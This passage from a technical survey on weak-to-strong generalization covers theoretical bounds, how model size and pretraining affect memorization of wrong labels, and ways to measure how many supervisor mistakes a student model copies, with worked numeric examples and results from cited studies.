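The projection account deals with numbers and averages, but many weak labels are categories that a deterministic supervisor assigns. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, covers that case. They argue that a student corrects a mistake when fitting it would force errors on similar, correctly labeled inputs.

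The supervisor from the first section accepts any answer that repeats words from the question, so it wrongly accepts "the blood vessels" as the organ that pumps blood. If the question is reworded to share no words with that answer, the supervisor correctly rejects it. A student that responds to the question's meaning treats both versions alike, so it cannot match both labels. If most versions have the correct label, the student matches more of the training labels by getting every version right.

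Lang and colleagues make this precise with two conditions. Robustness means that the student usually gives the same answer to an input and its neighbors, such as paraphrases. Expansion means that correctly labeled examples have enough neighbors among the mislabeled ones. If the expansion is c and the student is right on a large enough share of the correctly labeled examples, the neighbors of those examples make up at least c times that share of the mislabeled ones. For example, if c = 0.8 and the student is right on half of the correctly labeled examples, at least 40% of the mislabeled examples are neighbors of that half.

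Let α be the supervisor's error rate within one category, which the theorem assumes to be below one half. For a student that is robust on every input and fits the weak labels well enough, the bound is

student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

When c = 0, this reduces to the obvious limit that the student's error is at most its disagreement with the supervisor plus the supervisor's error. Expansion lowers the limit, and a further term raises it if the student is not robust everywhere.

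Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The supervisor was a rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. It gave no label when the counts were equal. A student whose only inputs are word counts can copy this rule perfectly by giving weight only to those two words. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that places sentences with similar meanings close together.

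| Reviews the rule labeled | Rule's error | Measured expansion | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truly negative | 11% | 0.85 | 4% |
| Truly positive | 33% | 0.50 | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. The bound was much lower for negative reviews (5%) than for positive ones (37%). The student also classified reviews that the rule had left unlabeled, with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones.

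The test used only one rule and one dataset. Finding the true value of c would require searching every classifier the student could learn, so the team estimated it by training on many random samples and taking the lowest value they found. Still, the student corrected one kind of the supervisor's mistakes and kept another. The rule's errors on positive reviews were more common and had fewer useful neighbors.

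### Errors that look random to the student

An error that follows a pattern in the supervisor's features may have no pattern in the student's. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with photographs of cars. The student identifies the brand from the logo, a simple feature, while the weaker supervisor relies on the car's shape, which is much more complex. Because the supervisor learned from a limited number of noisy labels, it makes mistakes that depend on the car's shape.

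These mistakes are nearly independent of the logo, so for a student that uses only logos, they are equivalent to random label noise and tend to cancel out. Dong and colleagues show that the error they cause is proportional to d/N, where d is the number of dimensions the student's features effectively use and N is the number of weak labels. A student with a smaller d therefore needs fewer labels to average the mistakes out.

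The result covers only errors that come from noise in the supervisor's training data. Other errors might be as predictable from the logo as from the shape. If the supervisor labeled every car of one brand as another brand, a student that identifies cars by their logos would easily learn the mistake.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. According to Li and Cai, both analyses find that the student inherits a supervisor's error in the directions that the two models' features share, and that the error weakens in other directions. Xue and colleagues also propose measures that predict, without correct labels, how well different pairs of models will perform, although these measures depend on particular assumptions about the features. Both accounts imply that a supervisor whose features differ from the student's passes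 on fewer mistakes than an equally accurate one with similar features. How similar real models' mistakes are is a separate empirical question.

### Improvement without a structural advantage

All these accounts assume the student has some advantage, such as better features or features that differ from the supervisor's. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Zeinalpour and Najafi, shows that no such advantage is necessary. In the paper's first model, the student and supervisor use the same p features and the same training method, linear regression that fits every training label exactly. When many solutions fit, the method picks the one with the smallest weights. Neither the student nor the supervisor uses early stopping or a penalty on large weights.

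The supervisor trains on noisy labels and fits the noise along with the signal. The student then trains on m new inputs that the supervisor labeled. If m is at least p, the labels determine all the supervisor's weights and the student copies the supervisor exactly. If m is smaller, the student recovers only the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in the span of its m inputs. This is again a projection, but the limit comes from the number of labels instead of the student's features.

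The loss can help because it is uneven. On average, the student keeps more of the supervisor's weights on features that vary a lot from input to input and less on features that barely vary. If the signal is relatively strong in the first group and the noise is relatively strong in the second, the student loses more noise than signal. If all features vary equally, signal and noise shrink by the same factor and the student never outperforms the supervisor.

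Zeinalpour and Najafi work out the result for features whose variance falls off as i^(−a), where i is the feature's rank. For a between 1 and 2, and very many features, the student beats the supervisor whenever the ratio m/p is fixed below one. For a between 2 and about 2.4, it does so only if m/p also exceeds a threshold. With a small fixed number of labels and little noise in the supervisor's training data, the student can do worse than the supervisor because it loses too much of the signal.

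In their second model, the student has more features than the supervisor. Either the number of labels or the number of features can then limit the student. They call the scarcer of the two the active bottleneck, and it determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out. When labels are the bottleneck, adding too many eventually removes the student's advantage.

The result refutes the claim that a student must be more capable than its supervisor to improve on it. It doesn't show that the same mechanism explains why large language models improve on their supervisors. The first model depends on the supervisor having fitted noise in its own training labels. A student that filters out such noise may still keep a bias that the supervisor would have had even with more training data. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to distillation experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in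 which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually erased the student's advantage over its teacher, even when the student was much more capable. Those experiments match the predicted pattern but don't identify its cause.

### A student that can express everything

The projection account predicts zero gain for a student so capable that S contains every function. Such a student can express all of the supervisor's error, so Q removes none of it and the student's error equals the supervisor's.

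We can see how this happens by extending the example from Li and Cai to give the student the direction it lacked. The student can then express the whole target, which removes the error of 2 that remained even with correct labels. But it can also express the rest of the supervisors' error. Both students therefore match their supervisors, with error rising from 3 to 5 in the first case and falling from 6 to 5 in the second.

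More generally, adding a feature perpendicular to the old ones lowers the student's error by the squared size of the target's component along that feature, and raises it by the squared size of the supervisor's error along that feature. The feature helps if the first quantity is larger. A richer student can therefore do better or worse when it learns from weak labels, depending on what its extra features express.

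Several results agree with the prediction. In both of Zeinalpour and Najafi's models, a student with enough labels and features copies the supervisor exactly. The word-count student can reproduce the film-review rule without correcting any of its errors. In the previous section's experiment, the OpenAI team gave linear students all of their supervisors' features and some extra ones, and the students barely improved.

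In ordinary fine-tuning, a large language model can probably represent a much smaller model's behavior on a narrow task, yet large students in the original experiments usually closed part of the gap. One reason is that training may not find a function even when the student can express it. Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Stanton and colleagues (2021) in which students with enough capacity to match their teachers still did not match them exactly, partly because optimization was difficult.

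Another reason is that real students train on limited data for only a few passes, so they may learn much less than they could represent in principle.

### Which assumptions fail for language models

The exact formulas assume that the student's features stay fixed. Full fine-tuning changes the features as well as the final layer, so the functions the student can reach no longer form a flat set, and training is no longer a projection onto one. Li and Cai cover this case only when the weights move so little that a linear approximation works. Even with fixed features, the split between inherited and filtered error holds only for a true projection. With early stopping or a penalty on large weights, the student shrinks the target as well as the error, and the two effects can interact.

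Classification breaks two more assumptions. Language models usually train with cross-entropy instead of squared error, and they turn their outputs into probabilities with a function called softmax. No single setting of the final layer may be able to produce a blend of two such models' probabilities, so the class is not convex. In a small simulation, Charikar and colleagues added a nonlinear function to the student's output and found that the relationship between gain and misfit still held, but their theorems do not cover that case.

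Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the need for a convex class and a reachable target. Their inequality covers a broad family of losses that includes squared error and a close relative of cross-entropy:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε

All the quantities are averages over both inputs and repeated training runs. The extra term ε is the student's distance from the truth multiplied by its distance from the average of all the supervisors that could have led to this particular student. If the student's predictions match that average, ε is zero and the student improves by at least the misfit.

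Dropping the assumptions weakens the guarantee. The inequality always holds, but it guarantees an improvement only if ε is smaller than the misfit, and a developer normally can't compute the average supervisor to check this. Xu and colleagues prove that in one example, linear regression with a penalty on large weights, ε approaches zero as the student grows. The misfit stays above zero because the penalty still limits how closely the student fits the labels, so a large enough student outperforms its supervisor.

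A student that matches the average of supervisors from different training runs can avoid mistakes that vary between runs, because these tend to cancel in the average. It still makes any mistake that all the supervisors share, whether that comes from a gap in the training data or a misleading feature they all use.

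## Model size and the memorization of wrong labels

The speed at which a student fits wrong labels partly determines how many of its supervisor's errors it learns in a few passes through the data. Larger networks generally fit wrong labels in fewer passes and fit more of them. Good pretraining has the opposite effect, at least when the errors are random.

### Why more weights make memorizing easier

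To memorize a wrong label, a network has to change its output on one example without spoiling its outputs on the others. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how few weights this takes. Their network has one layer of hidden units, which are the intermediate values that a network computes between its input and its output. With 2n + d weights, it can produce any labels at all on n examples that have d features each:

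1. Use d weights to turn each input into a single number, chosen so that no two examples share a number, and line the examples up in order.
2. Use n more weights as thresholds, one for each hidden unit. The first unit switches on just before the first example, the second just before the second, and so on.
3. Set the n output weights from left to right. Each unit affects only its own example and later ones, so its weight can fix that example's label without disturbing the earlier ones.

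For 10,000 examples with 1,000 features, this comes to 21,000 weights. A language model with half a billion weights has more than 20,000 times as many.

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (2019) cites several proofs that sufficiently wide networks can fit random labels.

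Size also affects how far a single training step moves the output. Let f(x) be the network's output on example x, and let g(x) be its gradient, the list of rates at which f(x) changes with each weight. One step of training on x changes the output on any input x′ by approximately

Δf(x′) ≈ −η r g(x′)·g(x)

where η is the step size, or learning rate, and r is the slope of the loss with respect to f(x). For x itself, the product g(x)·g(x) is a sum of squares with one term for each weight. More weights add more terms, so a step of the same size tends to move the output further toward the label. For a different input, the terms can be positive or negative and may largely cancel. The wrong label then goes in while the other outputs barely change.

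This is only a sketch. The size of the terms depends on how developers scale the initial weights, and they often use smaller steps for larger models.

### From random labels to language models

Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million weights fitted all of the random labels but scored 9.78% on test pictures, about the same as guessing. The same network scored 85.75% when trained on the correct labels. Fitting random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels.

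*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a network would have failed to fit the random labels if training could reach only a small, simple part of what the network can express in principle.

However, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) concluded in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks trained on real data first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and memorize afterward. They trained a network for one pass through the data from 100 different random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each example. With real data, it got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random data, error rates differed much less between examples.

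Arpit and colleagues also measured how network size affects the time needed to fit every training label. Extra hidden units shortened training much more when the data contained noise than when all of it was real. In that test they replaced images with random pixels and kept the labels, so it is only indirect evidence about wrong labels. In another test, on handwritten digits, networks trained on noisy data had to be larger to reach the best accuracy on new examples. The researchers suggest that a large network can fit the noisy examples without interfering with the rest. With random labels on CIFAR-10, though, they found no relationship between size and accuracy.

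The main evidence on how size affects memorization in language models comes from *Memorization Without Overfitting*, by Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022). They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion weights on 103 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text and counted how many passes through the text each model needed to predict 90% of the tokens correctly. Larger models needed fewer passes, even at the same learning rate. They also memorized more of the text before their predictions on new text began to get worse, so ordinary overfitting doesn't fully explain the result.

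When the task was to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, however, smaller models memorized faster for the first 60% to 70% of the text, and larger models were faster after that.

This measure counts every correct prediction as memorized, including words that any good language model would guess. Some of the larger models' lead may therefore come from learning English faster. In an experiment that isolates memorization better, adding a unique number to the start of each training passage sped up memorization in the 125-million-weight model, even after accounting for the larger vocabulary the numbers required. The number helps because it distinguishes each passage from the others, and names and figures in ordinary text may do the same. Tirumala and colleagues found that models memorized nouns and numbers faster than verbs and adjectives.

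### Which labels networks learn first

Two recent studies of arithmetic followed right and wrong labels separately, and they seem to disagree about the order.

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers. They gave 5% of the sums an answer in which every digit was wrong, and tracked the first digit of the model's answers during training. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct digit on almost all of the mislabeled sums, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong answers, and by the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them. The model followed a similar order on a second task, which required combining two facts about fictional people, but it never corrected all of the mislabeled items in that task.

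Model size also affected memorization. A model with 4 layers and a width of 256 memorized every wrong answer, while one with 8 layers and a width of 128 did not. Du and colleagues conclude that wider models memorize better. The comparison doesn't separate width from overall size, because in the usual design the wider model would also have about twice as many weights in its layers.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible sums, gave a share of these random wrong answers, and varied the hidden layer from 17 to 4,097 units. Wider networks fitted the training labels faster. At the start of training, accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the right ones, and this lead was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

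Their explanation starts from the fact that each training step used the whole training set. The step then follows the sum of two gradients, G_c from the correctly labeled examples and G_w from the wrongly labeled ones. The progress per wrong label is

s_w = G_w·(G_c + G_w) / (number of wrong labels)

and the progress per right label has the same form, with G_c in place of the first G_w. At the start, the two gradients partly opposed each other, but both kinds of label still made progress. Liu and Lu argue that the wrongly labeled examples, being few, can get the larger push per example. This is incomplete as an explanation, since a smaller group also contributes a smaller total gradient.

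They expect the effect to weaken or vanish when each training step uses a small batch of examples, as fine-tuning normally does, because an update that fits the wrong labels in one batch doesn't help fit those in the next.

Liu and Lu report the same order on the MNIST digits, but their numbers are weak evidence of memorization. With 5% of labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the right ones after one pass. After two passes, it matched 6.47% of the wrong labels and 46.29% of the right ones. A network that had memorized nothing and recognized 2.86% of the digits would output an incorrect digit for the other 97.14%. If the wrong labels were drawn evenly from the nine incorrect digits, each of these outputs would have a one-in-nine chance of matching a wrong label, so the network would match about 10.8% of the wrong labels. The same calculation for the second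 pass gives 6.0%. The network may simply have started with worse-than-chance guesses.

The clock arithmetic result is harder to dismiss, and it probably conflicts with *Reason to Rote* because the networks differ in how soon they can find the rule. In ordinary addition, thousands of training sums share digits. A model that used only the first digits of the two numbers could get the first digit of the answer right half the time. In the clock task, each number is a separate symbol that shares no digits with the others, and networks often find the rule only long after they have fitted the training set, a delay known as grokking. Until then, the right answers are as arbitrary to the network as the wrong ones, so it has to memorize both. Du and colleagues name grokking as an exception to the order they observed.

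A pretrained student is usually closer to the ordinary addition case because it can use what it learned in pretraining before it memorizes many individual labels.

### Flipped labels in language-model fine-tuning

If larger models memorize faster, random wrong labels might be expected to hurt them more. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three pretrained models, GPT-2 with 124 million weights, Qwen2 with half a billion and Llama-2 with 7 billion. The training sets had 20%, 30% or 40% of their labels corrupted at random, and the test sets were clean. These are the scores after training on clean labels and on labels with 40% corrupted:

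| Task and measure | GPT-2 | Qwen2 | Llama-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of reviews (accuracy) | 91.3 → 75.5 | 94.4 → 57.7 | 94.1 → 85.1 |
| Answering questions about a passage (word overlap with the right answer) | 35.5 → 31.6 | 68.0 → 49.7 | 85.7 → 73.9 |
| English-to-French translation (BLEU, overlap with a reference translation) | 5.1 → 1.8 | 44.8 → 42.7 | 52.0 → 50.4 |

The number of points lost did not rise or fall steadily with model size. The largest model lost the least on sentiment and translation, but on questions it lost three times as many points as the smallest. The middle model lost the most on two of the three tasks.

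The results are also erratic. Llama-2 scored higher on sentiment with 30% of labels flipped (95.1) than with none, and on questions it did much worse at 30% corruption (52.2) than at 40%. The models also differ in family and pretraining, not just size. The study checked one other possible confounder, the training method. It had trained all of GPT-2's weights but only small added modules in the larger models. Training only added modules in GPT-2 as well changed its sentiment accuracy at 40% corruption only from 75.5 to 73.9.

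These scores measure the damage at the end of training, not how quickly each model memorized its wrong labels, so they neither confirm nor contradict the findings on speed.

### Pretraining as protection against scattered errors

Some pretrained models are slow to memorize wrong labels. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, to find names in news text and classify them as people, places, organizations or other names. They scrambled up to half of the labels at random and saw three phases:

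- **Fitting.** Accuracy rose quickly on both training and new text.
- **Settling.** For several passes, accuracy hardly changed on either. The model kept giving its own answers on the mislabeled words and matched their false labels less often than random guessing would.
- **Memorization.** The model began to fit the false labels one by one, and its accuracy on new text fell.

During the settling phase, scrambling 30% of the labels reduced performance on new text by only 0.9%. The model's loss differed so clearly between rightly and wrongly labeled examples that simply grouping the training examples by loss could identify most of the false labels.

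Pretraining seems to be responsible for the settling phase. A copy of BERT that started from random weights had no distinct settling phase, while two other pretrained language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, did. But pretraining doesn't always delay the memorization of wrong labels. When Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image network on CIFAR-10, it began memorizing them immediately.

A model that fails to learn rare wrong labels will also fail to learn rare correct ones. BERT needed about 25 examples of a category before it began to predict that category at all, and around 100 before it predicted it well.

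A network's earlier training can also affect how long it takes to learn a single wrong label. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) compared two networks with the same architecture. One had learned from correct labels and classified 95.36% of test pictures correctly. The other had learned from labels with 50% noise and scored 58.35%. They then trained each one on a single picture of a deer labeled "cat". The more accurate network took 99 steps to learn the label, and the other took 2.

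The two networks were the same size, so size can't explain this difference. Accuracy may not fully explain it either, because the less accurate network had already been trained to fit wrong labels. Forouzesh and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a two-layer network, in which earlier training on cleaner labels makes random labels slower to fit. But when the new examples had correct labels, more accurate networks usually learned them faster.

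A strong student is usually larger and better pretrained than its supervisor. The extra size makes a wrong label easier to fit, but the label also conflicts with more of what the student already knows, which makes it harder to fit. Either effect can be larger, which may be one reason the fine-tuning results show no trend with size.

### Real annotation errors

All of these experiments used random label errors. *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared random errors with real errors made by people and automatic systems. The task was again to find and classify names in news text. The benchmark includes six imperfect sets of labels and one carefully corrected set for the same 5,885 sentences.

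For each imperfect set, they built two simulated versions with a similar number of errors. In one, they spread the errors uniformly over the possible labels. In the other, they matched the rate at which the real labels mislabeled each category as each of the others, but chose at random which words to mislabel. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained language model on each version and tested it on clean labels. The scores are F1, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right. Training on the corrected labels gave 94.0.

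| Source of the labels | Real error rate | F1 with real errors | F1 with simulated category confusions | F1 with uniform errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd workers, correct answer used if anyone gave it | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| Matching against lists of known names | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
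| Rules and other models, majority vote | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

Uniform errors did little harm even at high rates. Real errors lowered scores by about 17 points more on average. Scores with simulated category confusions were within 2.5 points of those with real errors, so most of the extra damage seems to come from which categories get confused. The majority-label account predicts this when a labeler usually misses one kind of name.

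The remaining gap of 2.5 points is probably an underestimate, because the simulated confusions had a somewhat higher error rate than the real labels in all six cases. The model still did better with the simulated confusions in five of them. The gap was largest for GPT-3.5's labels, the only set written by a single model. GPT-3.5 was not a weak supervisor in the sense used here, but its labels are probably the closest of the six sets to those a weak supervisor would give a student.

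Merdjanovska and colleagues then extended training to 100 passes over the data to see when the model fitted the errors. With simulated category confusions, the model's predictions at first matched the correct labels better than the labels it was trained on, and the model memorized the errors much later. With real errors, its predictions matched the wrong labels better from the start, with no separate period of learning the correct pattern. A smaller pretrained model behaved the same way. In a test on one of the six sets, a network with random initial weights also began fitting the real errors early.

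We can therefore infer little about realistic errors from BERT's long settling phase, even though both studies used text from the same news collection. Merdjanovska and colleagues describe the early fitting as immediate memorization, but they also suggest that real errors have patterns a model can learn. If so, the model is at least partly learning rules, and the mistakes should also appear on new text.

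The kinds of errors in the training labels also appeared in the model's mistakes on test sentences. Missed names made up 13.9% of those mistakes after training on the corrected labels, and 55.2% after training on the majority-vote crowd labels, in which they were 61.9% of the errors. With labels from lists of known names, missed names made up 65.4% of the errors in the training labels and 64.6% of the model's test mistakes. The model also learned to label organizations as places, a mistake it didn't make after training on the corrected labels.

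Errors in written reasoning seem to affect language models in a similar way. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites experiments by Havrilla and Iyer (2024) in which models tolerated many isolated mistakes in their training examples, such as single miscalculations, but even a few logical errors that corrupted every later step did much more harm.

### Fitting a label without copying the mistake

By the end of training, Du and colleagues' addition model reproduced nearly all of its 2,000 wrong training answers, yet it still got the first digit of nearly every new sum right. The researchers read off the answer that each layer would have produced if it had been the last. On the mislabeled sums, the model still computed the correct answer and then replaced it with the memorized one. One intermediate layer gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10% of the time. In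 the final layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%.

The model needed only small adjustments to replace correct answers with memorized wrong ones. For example, the training set gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. On that sum, the value of the most important hidden unit fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterward, but the unit's pattern across other sums stayed much the same. Restoring hidden-unit values from before memorization removed much of the model's ability to reproduce the wrong answers, while its answers to new sums remained correct.

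Only 5% of those labels were wrong, and Du and colleagues note that accuracy on new inputs eventually collapses as that share grows. A network may still have learned the rule when this happens. Liu and Lu trained networks on clock arithmetic with 80% of the answers wrong, and the networks then gave many wrong answers to new sums. Each hidden unit's weights formed a wave-like pattern, and keeping only the strongest frequency in each pattern brought accuracy on new sums close to 100%. This filter depends on knowing what the solution looks like, so it can't readily be used for language tasks.

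Memorized labels may also affect different networks differently. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) concludes that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". If that holds for weak-to-strong training, any side effects of memorization on new inputs would depend on the student, and there would be little reason to expect them to match the supervisor's mistakes.

Memorization speed is therefore a poor measure of error copying. Suppose two students each fit all 500 wrong labels in a training set of 10,000. The large student memorizes them one by one in two passes and still answers similar new questions correctly. The small student takes ten passes, but it learns that its supervisor accepts any answer that echoes the question and then accepts such answers everywhere, so it copies far more of the supervisor's errors.

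## Measuring how many mistakes the student copies

Researchers measure error copying on test questions that neither model has trained on, because on the student's training data, it can match the supervisor's mistakes just by memorizing them. For each question, they need the supervisor's answer, the student's answer and the correct one.

### Three agreement rates

Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test questions on which both models give the same answer. Burns and colleagues used it as a direct measure of imitation. They also reported it separately for questions the supervisor got right and wrong, because the overall figure is hard to interpret alone when it counts shared mistakes along with shared correct answers.

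Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. The supervisor is 70% accurate, the student is 75% accurate, and they agree on 80% of the questions. When two models disagree on a two-way question, exactly one of them is wrong. Adding their error rates therefore counts each disagreement once and each shared mistake twice, which gives

shared mistakes = (agreement + 1 − supervisor accuracy − student accuracy) / 2

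Here that is (0.80 + 1 − 0.70 − 0.75) / 2 = 0.175, or 175 questions. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor right | 625 | 75 | 700 |
| Supervisor wrong | 125 | 175 | 300 |

The student repeats 175 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes and adds 75 of its own. It agrees with the supervisor in 89% of the cases where the supervisor is right and 58% of the cases where the supervisor is wrong.

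A student that made no mistakes would agree with this supervisor on 70% of the questions. Burns and colleagues found that agreement after ordinary fine-tuning was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, and took this as a sign that students were imitating errors. In the example, agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy by 100 questions, which is the 175 shared mistakes minus the student's 75 new ones. If the student had repeated 175 mistakes and made 175 new ones, agreement would have equaled the supervisor's accuracy, so this comparison can miss a lot of copying.

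The student's agreement with the supervisor is higher than its own accuracy if it repeats more of the supervisor's mistakes than it corrects, as it does here (175 against 125). Burns and colleagues found a few cases where agreement was lower than the student's accuracy when they added the loss term that rewards confident predictions.

### Mistakes that models share without copying

Counting all 175 mistakes as copied overstates copying, because the student would probably have missed some of the 300 questions even without the weak labels. It may have misconceptions from pretraining, and some questions may be hard for any model.

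The problem is easiest to see when the student and supervisor are the same size. If we trained that student on correct labels, it would be close to a second copy of the supervisor. The two would give many of the same wrong answers even though neither had learned from the other.

Language models in general share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between accurate models that shared neither.

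*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure on its benchmark, where the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, worse than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Some of this overlap may have arisen because models on public leaderboards learned from other models' outputs. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

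### Subtracting the mistakes of a ground-truth student

To estimate how many shared mistakes the weak labels caused, we can train another copy of the student on correct labels. Experiments that report PGR already include this model, since it supplies the strong ceiling. We then count how many of the supervisor's mistakes it shares and subtract them:

copied mistakes ≈ mistakes shared after weak labels − mistakes shared after correct labels

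Suppose the student trained on weak labels shares 175 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes, a raw agreement rate of 58%. If the ground-truth student shares 90 of the 300, training on weak labels accounts for 175 − 90 = 85, or 28% of the supervisor's mistakes.

The 85 is a net figure. If the weakly trained student gets 10 of those 90 questions right, it repeats the supervisor's mistakes on the other 80, and the remaining 95 of its 175 shared mistakes are on questions that the ground-truth student answered correctly. In that case, weak labels have introduced 95 of the supervisor's mistakes and removed 10. Finding both numbers requires comparing the students question by question, because their totals give only the difference.

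Some of the 85 may also come from the weakly trained student being less accurate in general. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that helps separate the two effects. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent. In the example, it is 0.30 × 0.25, or 75 questions, for the weakly trained student. If the ground-truth student is 85% accurate, its expected overlap is 0.30 × 0.15, or 45 questions. So the higher error rate alone would account for 30 of the 85 extra shared mistakes. The remaining 55 reflect errors that fall on the same questions more often than independent errors would.

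More than 55 may have been copied, because copying mistakes is one way for a student to become less accurate. We could also train a third copy of the student on correct labels, with enough of them flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. If this student shared 110 of the supervisor's mistakes, the supervisor's particular error pattern would account for 65 mistakes, and the other 20 would come from having wrong labels at all.

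### Studies that include a control

Burns and colleagues trained students on ground-truth labels to calculate PGR, but they reported agreement only for students trained on weak labels. We therefore can't tell how many of the shared mistakes those students would have made even with ground-truth labels. The paper's comparison of two loss functions partly makes up for this. The confidence term reduced agreement mainly where the supervisor was wrong, so the students could avoid at least some of the mistakes they repeated under ordinary training.

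Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, provide a more complete control. They used four supervisors with roughly 1 to 3 billion weights and three students with 7 to 9 billion, which makes 12 pairs. Each pair was trained on 15 of the original language tasks, all with two possible answers. They also fine-tuned each student on correct labels, then sorted the test questions by whether this ground-truth student and the supervisor had answered correctly. The weakly trained student's accuracy in each group, averaged over the 12 pairs, was:

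| Who answered correctly | Accuracy of the weakly trained student |
| --- | --- |
| Both the supervisor and the ground-truth student | 97.2% |
| Only the ground-truth student | 71.9% |
| Only the supervisor | 42.2% |
| Neither | 12.2% |

The second row is the most informative about copying. On questions that the same model could answer after training on correct labels, the weakly trained student repeated the supervisor's mistake 28.1% of the time. Not all of this is copying, because fine-tuning on a different random half of the correctly labeled data changed about 10% of a model's answers. Questions that the supervisor gets wrong are probably harder than average, so the student's answers to them may be especially unstable.

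The supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy and the ground-truth students 86.3%, and at least one of the two was right on 89.2% of questions. On 1,000 test questions, the supervisor would therefore make roughly 208 mistakes, and the ground-truth student would share 108 of them. By the rates in the table, the weakly trained student would repeat about 95 of those 108 and 28 of the other 100. It would therefore share about 123 mistakes with the supervisor, only about 15 more than the ground-truth student.

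This estimate combines averages from tasks of different difficulty, and it implies a student accuracy of 83.9%, while the measured accuracy was 82.5%. But even if the supervisor shared all 14 missing mistakes, the excess would be only 29. Most of the mistakes these students shared with their supervisors probably had other causes. Plain fine-tuning might give a higher number, because Goel and colleagues trained with the confidence term, which reduces imitation.

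They made the same comparison on the examples the student had trained on. Where only the ground-truth student was right, the weakly trained student gave the supervisor's wrong answer 43.6% of the time, compared with 28.1% on test questions. Neither the supervisor nor the ground-truth student had trained on these examples, so they are comparable to the test questions. Some of the wrong labels the student fitted evidently did not affect its answers to new questions, as we'd expect from memorization.

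In their name-finding study, Merdjanovska and colleagues used a similar control, a model trained on corrected labels, but compared types of error instead of individual mistakes.

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained over 4,000 models and compared each student with two controls. One control had the same starting weights as the student but was trained independently of the teacher. The other was trained in the same way as the student, but with equal probabilities for every class in place of the teacher's outputs. They then subtracted the best control's agreement with the teacher from the student's, separately for inputs the teacher got right and inputs it got wrong.

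The excess agreement was mostly on the teacher's mistakes. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, it was 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong and just over 2 where the teacher was right. The student was also slightly more accurate than the independently trained control, at about 58% compared with 57.4%, so a student can copy its teacher's mistakes and still improve.

On one set of photographs, the excess agreement on mistakes was about 0.2 points when the teacher had fitted its training labels almost perfectly. It rose to about 12 points when the team trained the teacher on altered versions of the images, which made it fit those labels less closely. The students trained on the same images as the teacher, so a teacher that labeled nearly all of them correctly gave its student few mistakes to learn from, even if it made many on new images.

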